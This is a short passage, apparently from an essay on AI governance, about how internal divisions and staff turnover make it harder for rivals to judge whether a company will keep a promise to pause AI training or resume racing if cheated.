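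Exact thresholds are much less reliable when a company does not act as one rational player. A rival would need to know who has influence within the company and what they believe, and both can change during a pause. The company's reputation is also less informative when the people who earned it have left.

Internal divisions may do the most damage to a company's threat to resume racing if a rival cheats. Some employees who had welcomed the pause might refuse to restart training, or resign, and a rival that expected this would have more reason to cheat. But the same resistance would make it harder for the company to break its own promise to pause, so a rival that only wanted reassurance before pausing would have more reason to trust the company.
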